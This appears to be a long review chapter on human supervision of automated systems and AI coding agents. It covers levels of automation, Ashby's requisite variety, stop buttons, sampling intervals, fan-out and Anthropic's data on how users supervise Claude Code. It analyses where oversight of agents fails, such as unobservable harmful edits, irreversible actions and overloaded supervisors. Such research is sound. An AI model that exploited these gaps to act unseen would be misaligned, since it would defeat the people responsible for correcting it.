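| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to |
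| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

If the programmer doesn't respond, perhaps because she has left her desk, an agent at level 5 stops at its next decision, while an agent at level 6 carries on. Her veto at level 6 works only if it arrives within the time limit. From level 7 upwards, she can respond only after the agent has acted.

The scale's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues say later researchers forgot this restriction. A coding task contains hundreds of steps, and the same agent may open files at level 7 and delete them at level 5, so no single level describes the agent as a whole.

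Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, partly dealt with this by dividing the work into stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. One coding agent might search all the shop's files and find the cause of the wrong totals, but leave the programmer to choose and make the repair. Another might wait for her diagnosis and then edit forty files unaided. The first agent automates the early stages and the second automates the last, so a fault could reach her as a wrong diagnosis from the first or as forty wrong edits from the second. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge each arrangement first by its effects on the person, such as workload and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how much harm its wrong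 actions could do.

### Dividing work that people and machines do together

Johnson and colleagues object that both schemes treat the work as something to divide between person and computer, when each one's part depends on the other's. They also dispute that the levels form a scale. A computer that only supplies options may have more power than one that selects among them, though it seems to have less. This can happen when it filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what was left out, as when a programmer is shown only three of four possible repairs.

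Johnson and colleagues' clearest example is level 6 in its longer, original form. The computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop it, so the person must watch and judge while the computer works. Yet the original list of what each does at that level includes no function for stopping. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the focus on levels may explain the omission. They think the stages of the 2000 model highlight differences between functions but still leave out how the functions depend on one another.

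They would have the designer list what each side needs from the other at every step, instead of choosing a level. To approve an action, a person needs to know what the action is, the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. The computer needs the approval and any limits on what it may do. The work can't go on without some of these items, while others, such as a warning that the job is running late, are useful but optional. This list is more help to someone building an approval prompt than level 5, which specifies that the person must approve but not what they need to see first. The designer still has to test which items people use.

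In shared control, the person and the machine act at the same time, whereas in traded control they take turns. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces this distinction to Sheridan and Verplank. In one form of shared control, a motor turns a car's steering wheel while the driver also holds it. The driver can feel what the automation is about to do and push against it before the car turns. A buzzer that warns of a lane departure isn't shared control, because it doesn't steer. A car that drives itself and then returns control to the driver is trading control. By this standard, so is a programmer who approves an agent's edits one at a time.

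Abbink and colleagues think trading control may be the better choice when the machine can reliably detect that it needs help and alert the person early enough for them to respond. The person can then safely do something else. They recommend sharing control where conditions can quickly change in ways the machine's designers didn't foresee. They hope shared control will avoid many of the known problems of traded control, but admit that solid evidence is lacking. Researchers, themselves included, had mostly compared shared control with manual control rather than with the traded control it is meant to replace.

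### Do the levels predict anything?

Sheridan wrote in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (reported in Canellas and Haga, 2020), so some of the argument is about a claim he says he never made. Johnson and colleagues quote an earlier remark of his that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Other researchers do use levels to predict how people will perform, and the dispute over that use is about evidence.

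The main prediction is the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation, meaning higher levels of automation or automation of later stages, should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues reviewed 18 experiments and found support for this prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 used anyone other than students. They compare those four with one of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator. Most of the relations between the degree of automation and the measured outcomes were zero. In an experiment with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no consistent relation to any of the six measures.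 Among the nuclear operators, awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation.

They also report that practitioners had tried the levels and dropped them. Several airlines wrote rigid levels into their policies for pilots, then found that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

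David Kaber, an engineer whose article Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, accepted that single experiments conflict but defended the levels because they are useful and designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts badly isn't useful, and that the lack of a replacement doesn't make it right. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) took a middle course and argued that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning published a further critique in 2019. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the finding of no effect from the degree of automation ("DOA") did not come from a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

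The earlier table gives this reply some support. Of its five experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers reports what happened when people had to return to manual work, which is when higher levels of automation are supposed to do the most harm. The table is fairly good evidence that the levels predict little about skilled people while complex automation is working, but much weaker evidence about what happens after a failure. The levels are still a convenient way to describe who may do what at a single step, which is close to their original purpose.

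### A field without a general theory

In 1980, Moray wrote that researchers had several well-developed models of the person as a manual controller but no general theory of supervisory control. He found very little direct research on supervisory control, and extrapolated most of his review from more conventional experiments. He had reason to be uneasy about this, because plant work differs from a laboratory task, where the goal is clear, the rules stay fixed and the experimenter decides what happens. A plant operator often has to infer detailed goals from a general command, may choose among many strategies, and works on a system that can change.

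The crossover model doesn't carry over to such work, because it requires a measurable error and an equation for the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that formal control theory would require equations relating a supervised system's outputs to its inputs and disturbances, and a numerical measure of how good each result is. They thought designers might aim for this, knowing they could not achieve it in practice. Their workshop concluded that no single or simple model was appropriate at the time.

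Researchers have since added frameworks and models for parts of the problem. The stages proposed in 2000 let designers describe their choices, and the work on degrees of automation uses those choices to make testable predictions. Interdependence analysis lists what must pass between person and machine. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley presents the 2017 Human-Autonomy System Oversight model, which connects design choices to the supervisor's attention and engagement. None of these yields a limit comparable to τ·ωc = π/2.

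Sheridan came to doubt that researchers should aim for a single theory. In *Automation*, he compares modelling the supervisor to modelling "management", where nobody expects one model to cover everything a manager does. He expected researchers to make progress on the supervisor's separate functions, each with its own models of attention, memory, decision or control.

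## How much must a supervisor know and be able to change?

One general limit on supervisors predates the idea of supervisory control. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) showed that a controller with too few different responses cannot hold a process to a single outcome, however quick or skilful the controller is. He called the number of distinguishable states or responses a system has its variety. Some writers now use his result to argue that people cannot oversee fast AI agents without a great deal of help. However, his result is a theorem about tables, and it supports that argument only if the supervisor's situation fits the kind of table he assumed.

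### Ashby's game

Ashby described regulation as a game between a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table. R sees the row and then picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and R's goal is to make it *a*.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could force *b* or *c* just as easily, so it has complete control of the outcome. But to have this control, R needs a different response to each disturbance. If R always plays α, D decides the outcome.

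Ashby then drew a table with nine rows and three columns in which no letter appears twice in the same column. Three columns can therefore supply the same letter for at most three rows, so nine rows must produce at least three different outcomes. In any such table, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summed up as "only variety can destroy variety". R can't always reach this minimum. In Ashby's table, the arrangement of the letters means the best R can do is five outcomes.

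The law also has a form for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, eight have 3 bits and sixteen have 4. Write H(D) for the entropy of the disturbances, H(R) for that of the responses and H(E) for that of the outcomes, and H(D|R) for the uncertainty about D that remains once R is known. The rule that no letter repeats in a column becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Since H(D) + H(R|D) and H(R) + H(D|R) both equal the joint entropy of D and R,

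H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

If R always answers the same disturbance in the same way, H(R|D) is zero, which leaves

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

### Sixteen failures and two responses

Suppose an autopilot can fail in sixteen equally likely ways, each of which puts the ship on a different wrong heading, and the sixteen headings are evenly spaced around the compass. The officer of the watch can either leave the ship alone or turn it through 180°. Under either response, different failures lead to different headings, so Ashby's condition holds and at least 16/2 = 8 headings must remain possible. She reaches that minimum by turning the ship whenever it is heading into the western half of the compass, but the eight remaining headings are all still wrong. In terms of entropy, the failures have 4 bits and her choice between two responses removes 1, which leaves 3 bits,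 or eight equally likely headings.

With four different turns, she could reduce the sixteen headings to four at best. With sixteen well-chosen turns, she could always bring the ship back to the ordered course if she knew which failure had happened. If she could tell only whether the ship was heading east or west, she could choose only one turn for east and one for west, and at least eight headings would remain. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

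One of Ashby's exercises applies this to a ship. The engine-room telegraph can order one of nine speeds every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty positions every second. Together they carry about 6.3 bits per second, nearly all of it through the wheel. Experience had shown that these controls were usually enough, so Ashby asks the reader to use this rate to estimate the greatest disturbance that normally threatens a ship.

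### The stop button

Now suppose the officer can stop the engine instead of turning the ship. The ship is in calm, open water, where it can safely come to rest on any heading.

| Condition | Leave running | Turn through 180° | Stop the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | On course | Opposite course | Stopped safely |
| Any of sixteen failures | Sixteen wrong headings | Sixteen wrong headings | Stopped safely |

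The last column breaks Ashby's condition, because sixteen different failures lead to the same outcome. The officer now needs only two responses, leaving a sound ship running and stopping a faulty one. She needn't know which of the sixteen failures has occurred.

Ashby knew of such cases. He excluded tables with repeated letters because they made R's game "too easy to be of interest", and later extended the law to cover them. If each outcome appears k times in its column, the minimum number of distinct outcomes falls from r/c to r/(k·c). In one of his tables, R can force the outcome *a* against all five disturbances with only two responses, one of which works against four of them.

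A safety engineer may want a game that a mathematician would find too easy, in which one response works against many failures. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law of requisite variety a limited tautology and warned that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss ways to design effective controllers. Ashby would have accepted part of this. He wrote that the law does not depend on experiment, and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. But whether a real process fits Ashby's table is an empirical question, and a designer who assumes that sixteen failures always need sixteen responses will overlook options such as a stop button.

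A supervisor with a stop button only has to decide whether to press it, but she may have to observe a great deal to make that decision. Suppose a programmer's agent has edited forty files. The programmer may have to read all forty to find out whether any of the edits is harmful. If harmful and harmless edits look the same on her screen, the relevant state is unobservable, and she can only stop the agent every time or never.

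*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives a similar example of a user who approves only an agent's high-level plan and so can't catch a wrong value in the detailed commands that follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that a "human in the loop" is a meaningful solution only if that person can independently see what is happening in the loop. The agent's own report doesn't meet that standard, since the same fault may corrupt both the work and the report.

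Pressing the button also has to leave the system in a safe state. If an agent stops halfway through converting a shop's order records, some are in the old format and some in the new, and the mixture depends on when the programmer pressed the button. Different failures then lead to different outcomes again. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches may not work at all against irreversible actions. Even when stopping is safe, it doesn't complete the task. An officer who stops the ship at every doubt is safe from all sixteen failures but may never deliver the cargo. To finish the voyage, someone has to repair the autopilot or steer by hand, and both require more than two responses.

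### Does the law rule out human oversight?

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a way for companies to govern AI agents. It argues that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their freedom, while a person's variety is fixed, and concludes that "unaided human oversight fails mathematically, not managerially". *Cybernetics and the "human-on-the-loop" in agentic coding*, a practitioner's article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, applies the same law to programmers. It warns that people who try to review every change will fail or slow the agents down, and recommends that they steer the whole system from outside.

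Part of this does follow from Ashby's law. If two hundred agents can fail in thousands of ways, and each failure needs a different response, one person with only a handful of responses can't correct them all, however hard they try. An approval prompt that offers only "allow" and "refuse" carries at most one bit of information. The person can block a wrong action by refusing, but can't tell the agent what the right one would be. This gives some support to the demand in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that oversight include meaningful alternatives.

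The wider conclusion doesn't follow from the formulas that Telukunta and colleagues give. They write that the variety of the oversight system, H(O), must satisfy

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour. The right-hand side is the amount of information that the overseer's behaviour carries about the agents' behaviour. This can never exceed H(O), so the inequality is true of every overseer. Someone who tosses a coin without looking at the agents satisfies it, because 1 ≥ 0. So does someone who is asleep, because 0 ≥ 0. A condition that nobody can fail can't show that human oversight fails.

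Their other condition can fail. It requires that

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

even when the agents are at their busiest. V is variety and G is the gain from aids such as automatic sorting of cases, summaries and AI assistance. The trouble is that it counts everything the agents do as variety that someone must match. An agent may correct a rounding error in a hundred acceptable ways, and the programmer needs no separate response to each. Ashby's law concerns only differences that would reach the outcome she cares about.

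Ashby had made a similar argument about political power. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, amounted under the law of requisite variety to the regulating power of one man, though he added that only the future could test whether this was true. But the same chapter shows how one person can control an outcome without handling every disturbance. Suppose a controller chooses the target, and a regulator carries out the controller's orders by handling the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control of the outcome and needs only enough variety to name the target.

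A supervisor with a good autopilot is nearly in C's position. She doesn't have to match the variety of the waves, because the inner loop does. She needs responses for cases where the inner loop fails or works towards the wrong target. The number of such cases, and the number that a stop would make safe, depend on the task and aren't given by any theorem.

Telukunta and colleagues claim only that *unaided* oversight fails, and the controls they list include kill switches, automatic circuit breakers, restricted access to tools and ways to roll back an agent's actions. Several of these controls either prevent faults or respond to many different faults by putting the system into one safe state. Their practical advice is therefore better than their mathematical argument for it.

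*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law more carefully. It argues that a one-time audit cannot be the only form of oversight, because a fleet of agents keeps producing new behaviour. The paper describes this reasoning as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". It adds that a legal requirement can be regulated in Ashby's sense only if someone can measure whether it holds, receives that measurement, and has a decision rule and an intervention tied to it.

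Variety is not enough on its own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four requirements for being in control, along with the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, and subsystems whose goals agree well enough with the overall one. In the paper, variety also depends on how often a controller can intervene and whether its decision-making will use the power it has, so a supervisor who would never dare to press the stop button has less variety than her control panel provides.

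### Filtering information and widening the means of action

A supervisor can gain more control by reducing the variety that reaches her or by increasing the effect of her own actions. Stafford Beer, who applied Ashby's ideas to management, called these attenuation and amplification.

In an example from Thoughtworks, a developer stops reading 200 logs a day and relies on a dashboard that alerts her only when the agents' success rate drops below 98%. She has much less to read, but she can now detect only the failures that trigger the alert. If the agents attempt 1,000 tasks a day, 20 can fail every day without triggering it, and all 20 could be cases where the shop charged a customer twice. An alert for any double charge would be just as short, and she would know from it when to stop the agents.

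The condition involving G doesn't capture this difference. A filter that shows the supervisor one case in fifty lets her cover fifty times as many cases, so G is 50 whether the case it shows is the dangerous one or a harmless one. Telukunta and colleagues partly allow for this by asking companies to measure approval quality and hold drills.

Thoughtworks recommends that the developer also check what the dashboard leaves out, for example by closely reading three randomly chosen complex changes each week. Suppose 5% of such changes contain a fault that the dashboard hides, and she recognises it whenever she sees it. Reading three changes gives her a 14% chance of finding the fault in any one week, and about a 79% chance over ten weeks. Spot checks will therefore eventually reveal a common hidden fault, but they are a poor defence against a rare one or one that does its damage in the first week.

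Designers can also block a disturbance so that nobody has to respond to it. Ashby contrasts the tortoise, whose shell stops bites and blows of every kind, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch and parry each thrust. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference article, includes this passive buffering as a term K. With varieties measured as logarithms,

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

The programmer at the online shop built a kind of shell when she told her agent to edit only the folder that handles orders, but an instruction works only while the agent follows it. If she also removes the agent's permission to write to other folders, she no longer needs to watch for direct edits to the accounting software.

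Amplification increases what the supervisor can do. A developer can write down her security and design rules once and have every agent read them before every task. She can also undo many different wrong edits with a single command that restores yesterday's version of the files. Neither measure helps her notice a fault she didn't foresee, so a supervisor may have ample means of action and still not know when to use them.

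### Must a good supervisor have a model?

Telukunta and colleagues and Thoughtworks also rely on a claim known as the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that regulating a system requires making a model of it. If they were right in the ordinary sense of "model", a supervisor without a good picture of the machine could never supervise it well.

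Conant and Ashby define a good regulator as one that keeps the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. If a regulator's responses to the same state of the system sometimes lead to outcome x and sometimes to y, it can lower the entropy by shifting some of its choices towards whichever outcome is more common overall. For example, if x and y are the only outcomes and occur 60% and 40% of the time, a shift to 70% and 30% lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. A regulator that has reached the minimum can't be improved this way, so it must produce only one outcome in each state. If several responses produce that outcome, it can keep one and drop the others, which leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state. They call this regulator a model because its actions are the states of the system seen through a mapping.

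The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that it covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and that others may do equally well without being models, though they are unnecessarily complex. The mapping from states to responses can also be trivial. A regulator that stops the ship in every state assigns one response to each state and leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so it counts as perfect.

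A commenter on Wentworth's later post about the theorem describes a regulator that lets the streets fill with garbage because dirty streets are easier to guarantee than clean ones. Another replies that the paper defines "good" as keeping outcomes regular, not desirable. That is a fair defence of the proof, but supervisors want desirable outcomes. Low entropy is also a poor measure of safety, since a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs adds only about 0.01 bits of entropy.

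Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the 1970 paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He objects that the regulator in the proof sees the state of the system directly, so a device that merely copies its input counts as a model. Even if the regulator sees only clues from which it could work out the state, the proof shows only that it behaves *as if* it worked out the state first, not that it does so internally.

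Wentworth then found four conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator makes the best possible decisions. It receives information in at least two parts, so it must remember something from the earlier part. It stores as little as it can. And the later information can set it many different tasks, so that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. A regulator that meets all four conditions must store exactly the probability of each state of the system given the earlier information. The result doesn't describe people directly, because no human supervisor decides perfectly or remembers only what she needs. But it explains why a supervisor who can't predict what she will have to decide needs to know more than one with a single fixed task.

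Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, keep the general claim but change what it means to have a model. In their definition, a regulator succeeds if it and its environment can stay indefinitely within a set of acceptable joint states. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as the regulator acts and senses. The interpretation depends partly on the observer, and the beliefs may be trivial, as with their example of a doorstop, which holds a door open without sensing or remembering anything. Under the theorem, an observer can say that the doorstop has a model, but nobody needs to build one into it. Virgo and colleagues reject the conclusion that designers must always begin with a model.

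### What the supervisor's model must contain

A supervisor's mental model therefore needs to distinguish two states of the machine only if they call for different actions. To use a stop button well, she needs to know which signs distinguish a sound process from a faulty one, what state the process will be in after a stop, and which faults her display wouldn't show. Repair requires much more knowledge, because she must work out which fault has occurred and how each possible correction would affect it, just as the officer must know the actual heading before choosing among sixteen turns.

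Feedforward also requires the supervisor to know what causes trouble. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in a stream of icy air, whose skin detects the cold so that its body can produce extra heat before its blood cools. Similarly, a programmer who knows that the accounting software uses a shared library can stop an agent from changing that library before any totals come out wrong.

A supervisor's model of a machine has to change when the machine does. Conant and Ashby noted that if a system's behaviour drifts slowly, the best mapping from states to responses drifts with it. If a supplier replaces the language model inside the programmer's agent, her experience of the old agent's mistakes may no longer help her decide what to check.

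## How often must a supervisor look, and how many machines can one person watch?

A supervisor who knows which signs of trouble matter still has to look at them in time. She can read only one instrument or one agent's log at a time, and each machine can safely go unchecked for only so long, which limits how many she can watch.

### Glances at a bank of dials

John Senders, an American psychologist, used a theorem from communications engineering to work out how often someone must look at an instrument with a moving pointer. To reconstruct a signal that changes at up to W cycles a second, which engineers call its bandwidth, an observer has to sample it 2W times a second. A pointer that swings back and forth once a second therefore needs two looks a second. Someone who glances at it only once a second sees it in the same place every time and may think it is still.

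If each glance takes 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement, a person can make at most 2.5 glances a second. Following a signal takes two glances per cycle, so the bandwidths of all the instruments can add up to at most 1.25 cycles a second. Above that total, the person can't check every instrument as often as needed.

Senders tested the rule in an experiment published in 1964 (described in Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018, *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*). Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. On average they looked at each dial 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, close to the predicted 2W.

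His later experiments, with six dials and five high school students, fitted the rule much less well. Glances per second still rose almost linearly with bandwidth, but followed 0.18 + 0.61W instead of 2W. For the fastest dial (W = 0.48), the rule requires 0.96 glances a second, but the fitted line gives about 0.47. For the slowest (W = 0.03), the rule requires 0.06 and the line gives about 0.20. The students therefore looked at the slow dials too often and the fast ones too seldom. Senders suspected that they forgot where the slow pointers had been and went back to check. They may also have read each pointer's speed as well as its position, which lowers the required rate from 2W to W. But the undergraduates could have done the same, so this can't explain why the two groups differed.

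In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) proposed that when people next look at a dial depends on what they saw in the last glance, rather than on a fixed schedule. An observer should look again sooner at a pointer close to its limit than at one in the middle of its range. Senders couldn't test this because he had filmed people's eyes without recording where the pointers were at the same moment.

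Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker that did record both. The line relating glances to bandwidth was almost identical to the one Senders found, although his students had practised for at least ten hours and Eisma's for 20 seconds on a single dial. Eisma's students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a pointer near its limit as at one 45° away, and fast movement also drew their eyes, so they were not keeping to a schedule.

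The students caught only about half of the crossings, and 31% on the slowest dial. Crossings came roughly once a second, and the students had to press a key within half a second of each, so they were overloaded, and their score is weak evidence of how well someone would catch a rare failure. When the fast dials were in the middle of the panel, the students matched their glances to bandwidth better and caught 53% of crossings, compared with 48% when the fast dials were in the corners.

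*Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested whether people notice a fast-moving pointer from the corner of the eye before they look at it directly. In half the trials, 33 students saw the dials through a round window that followed their gaze and showed only about one dial at a time. With the window, detection fell from 46.8% to 31.1%, and the students hardly favoured the fast dials any more. Much of their apparent skill in dividing attention had come from seeing movement at the edge of vision. People with weeks of practice might rely more on what they had learned about each dial, but the experiment was too short to show this.

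A programmer with several agents in separate windows may be in much the same position as those students. If a hidden window gives no sign that its agent has gone wrong, she has only her memory and expectations to go on when deciding when to open it.

Real plants are in one respect easier to monitor than Senders's dials, which moved independently. Moray points out that the parts of a man-made system are closely coupled, so a reading from one contains information about its neighbours. An operator who sees a tank's temperature rise can guess at its pressure. Adding up 2W over every instrument in a control room therefore overstates how often the operator has to look.

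### The price of a look

The 2W rule applies to an observer who wants to follow everything a signal does. Most supervisors only need to know enough to act in time, and they have other uses for their attention. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for finding the interval between looks with the best overall payoff when the supervisor resets the controls after every look. The procedure calculates the value of a look before she takes it by averaging over what she might see and what she would then do.

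A much simpler calculation shows the balance. Suppose a look costs c minutes of the supervisor's time, and she looks every T minutes. Faults occur at random at an average rate of f per minute, and each one costs d minutes of repair for every minute that it goes unnoticed. If faults are rare, one that occurs between two looks goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average. The total cost per minute is then

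c/T + f·d·T/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/(f·d)).

Suppose the programmer needs 4 minutes to read what her agent has done. The agent takes a wrong turn about once in 100 minutes, and each minute of work in the wrong direction takes her 2 minutes to put right. She should look about every √(8/0.02) = 20 minutes. If repairs took four times as long, she should look twice as often. She needn't be exact, because looking every 10 minutes or every 40 raises the total time spent checking and repairing by only a quarter. But the formula assumes that harm grows steadily with time. It doesn't work for an agent that could delete the customer database in a second, because she couldn't practically look often enough to catch the harm before it was complete.

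People don't instinctively choose the best interval between looks. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which people predicted a randomly varying signal and were penalized for each sample they took and for the size of their errors. They consistently fell short of the best strategy in several ways.

While a supervisor looks at one machine, they may miss something on another. Jaime Carbonell built a model around this problem in 1966, which Eisma and colleagues summarise. In the model, each instrument's risk combines the chance that it has crossed its limit with the harm if it has. The risk grows from the moment the observer looks away, and the best policy is to look next at the instrument with the greatest risk. A supervisor should therefore check an agent with access to live orders before one that edits a test copy, even if both make mistakes equally often. Carbonell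 and colleagues, including Senders, tested the model successfully in 1968, but it has received little attention since.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers ask how many machines one person can run. They define neglect time (NT) as how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) as how long the person needs to get it working well again. While one machine runs unattended, the person can serve NT/IT others. Counting that machine too, the largest number of identical machines, or fan-out, is

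FO = NT/IT + 1.

If the programmer's agents each work for 20 minutes and then need 4 minutes of her time, she can run 20/4 + 1 = 6 of them. Attending to all six takes her 24 minutes, the length of one agent's full cycle. This leaves her no spare time, and it works only if no two agents need her at once.

They won't, so some will stand idle until she is free. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies the control of unmanned aircraft, corrected the formula by adding waiting time (WT) to the time that each interaction takes up:

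FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

With 2 minutes of waiting, the programmer's limit falls from six agents to 20/6 + 1, or about four.

### Where the waiting comes from

The waiting time in this formula depends on how busy the supervisor is, so it isn't a fixed property of the machines. Suppose a large group of agents sends her ten requests an hour, and each takes her 5 minutes on average. She is busy for 50 minutes of each hour, or 83% of the time. With 10 minutes left over, she seems able to cope.

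In the simplest random queue, requests arrive independently of one another and handling times vary widely around their average. Let r be the rate of arrival, S the average handling time and w the average wait. A request spends w + S in the system, so a new one finds r·(w + S) others ahead of it on average. Each of those will need another S. (This includes the one she is working on, because with handling times of this kind, the time already spent on a request says nothing about how much is left.) So

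w = r·S·(w + S).

Writing u for r·S, the fraction of time she is busy, gives

w = S·u/(1 − u).

With u at 0.83 and S at 5 minutes, the average wait is 25 minutes. At six requests an hour it would be 5 minutes, and at eleven, 55. If every request took exactly 5 minutes, the average wait at ten an hour would still be 12.5 minutes, because requests sometimes arrive close together. The ten free minutes in each hour don't prevent queues, since she can't save them for the next rush.

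For a small fixed group of agents, this queue is too pessimistic, because an agent that is waiting sends no new requests. The same kind of calculation works for a fixed group. Here are the results if neglect and interaction times average 20 and 4 minutes but vary at random:

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 min | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 min | 4.0 |
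| 8 | 93% | 10.4 min | 4.6 |

So six agents do the work of four, and adding two more mostly adds waiting. However many she starts, no more than five will be working on average, because she can restart only one every 4 minutes and each then runs for 20. The 2-minute wait in the programmer's example is about right for four agents but much too short for six.

An agent that stops safely while it waits for its supervisor only wastes time, but one that keeps going in the wrong direction also leaves more to repair the longer it waits. Ferrell's operators could not have left an unstable machine alone for the same reason.

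### One operator, several vehicles

Experiments with simulated vehicles suggest that people's performance starts to fall well before they are busy all the time. In 2007, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported a study in which 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. The missiles flew themselves, so the operators only had to replan. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance drops noticeably once an operator is busy for more than about 70% of the time.

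At 70%, each request in the random queue already waits 2.3 times as long as it takes to handle. The threshold therefore needn't reflect mental fatigue, although the fall in awareness suggests that queueing wasn't the only problem.

In 2008, Cummings and Paul Mitchell distinguished three reasons an aircraft might wait for its operator in a simulation of several unmanned aircraft: she is working out what it is doing, she is dealing with another aircraft, or she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Including all three cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by up to 67%, and failure to notice accounted for most of the delay. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

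Making machines more independent lengthens neglect times, which shortens the queue of machines waiting for the supervisor. But it also gives her less reason to check each machine and more to work out when she does, which makes it harder to raise fan-out this way.

### What programmers do with one agent

The best large body of evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It analysed how people used the company's own coding agent, Claude Code, between late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

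More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. In this study, a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check every step beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users direct their attention better, much as the students with the dials looked at the pointers that were close to a limit. The increase in interruptions supports this interpretation, because people who had stopped watching should interrupt less.

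Alternatively, people may come to trust the agent because nothing terrible has happened yet, or get tired of clicking, and interruptions may rise for reasons unrelated to vigilance. Anthropic had its model Claude sort interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 19%, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. The 9% figure therefore includes impatient users who stop a slow agent as well as careful ones who catch a dangerous command.

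The rate per turn may also mislead, because longer turns offer more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt set off about 5 actions when the user seemed a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed an expert. If new and experienced users differed by as much, new users who interrupted 5% of turns would interrupt once per 100 actions, while experienced users who interrupted 9% would do so less often, once per 133. This is only an illustration, since expertise at a task isn't the same as time spent with the product, but the rise from 5% to 9% need not mean closer supervision.

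Anthropic acknowledges several other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people finally changing a default they never liked. Nearly all the sessions involve software, which people can test and compare before release more easily than legal advice, for example. There may also be a selection effect, because people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it.

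Choosing between the two readings requires knowing how many harmful actions the agents took, how many of them users stopped, and how quickly. Counts of approvals and interruptions don't provide this information. They show that experienced users are often unwilling to approve every action, but not that the work is as safe without that approval. Anthropic nevertheless advises governments against requiring approval of every action, arguing that it would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That may be right, but Anthropic sells the agent, and the study lacks the evidence about missed errors needed to support its advice.

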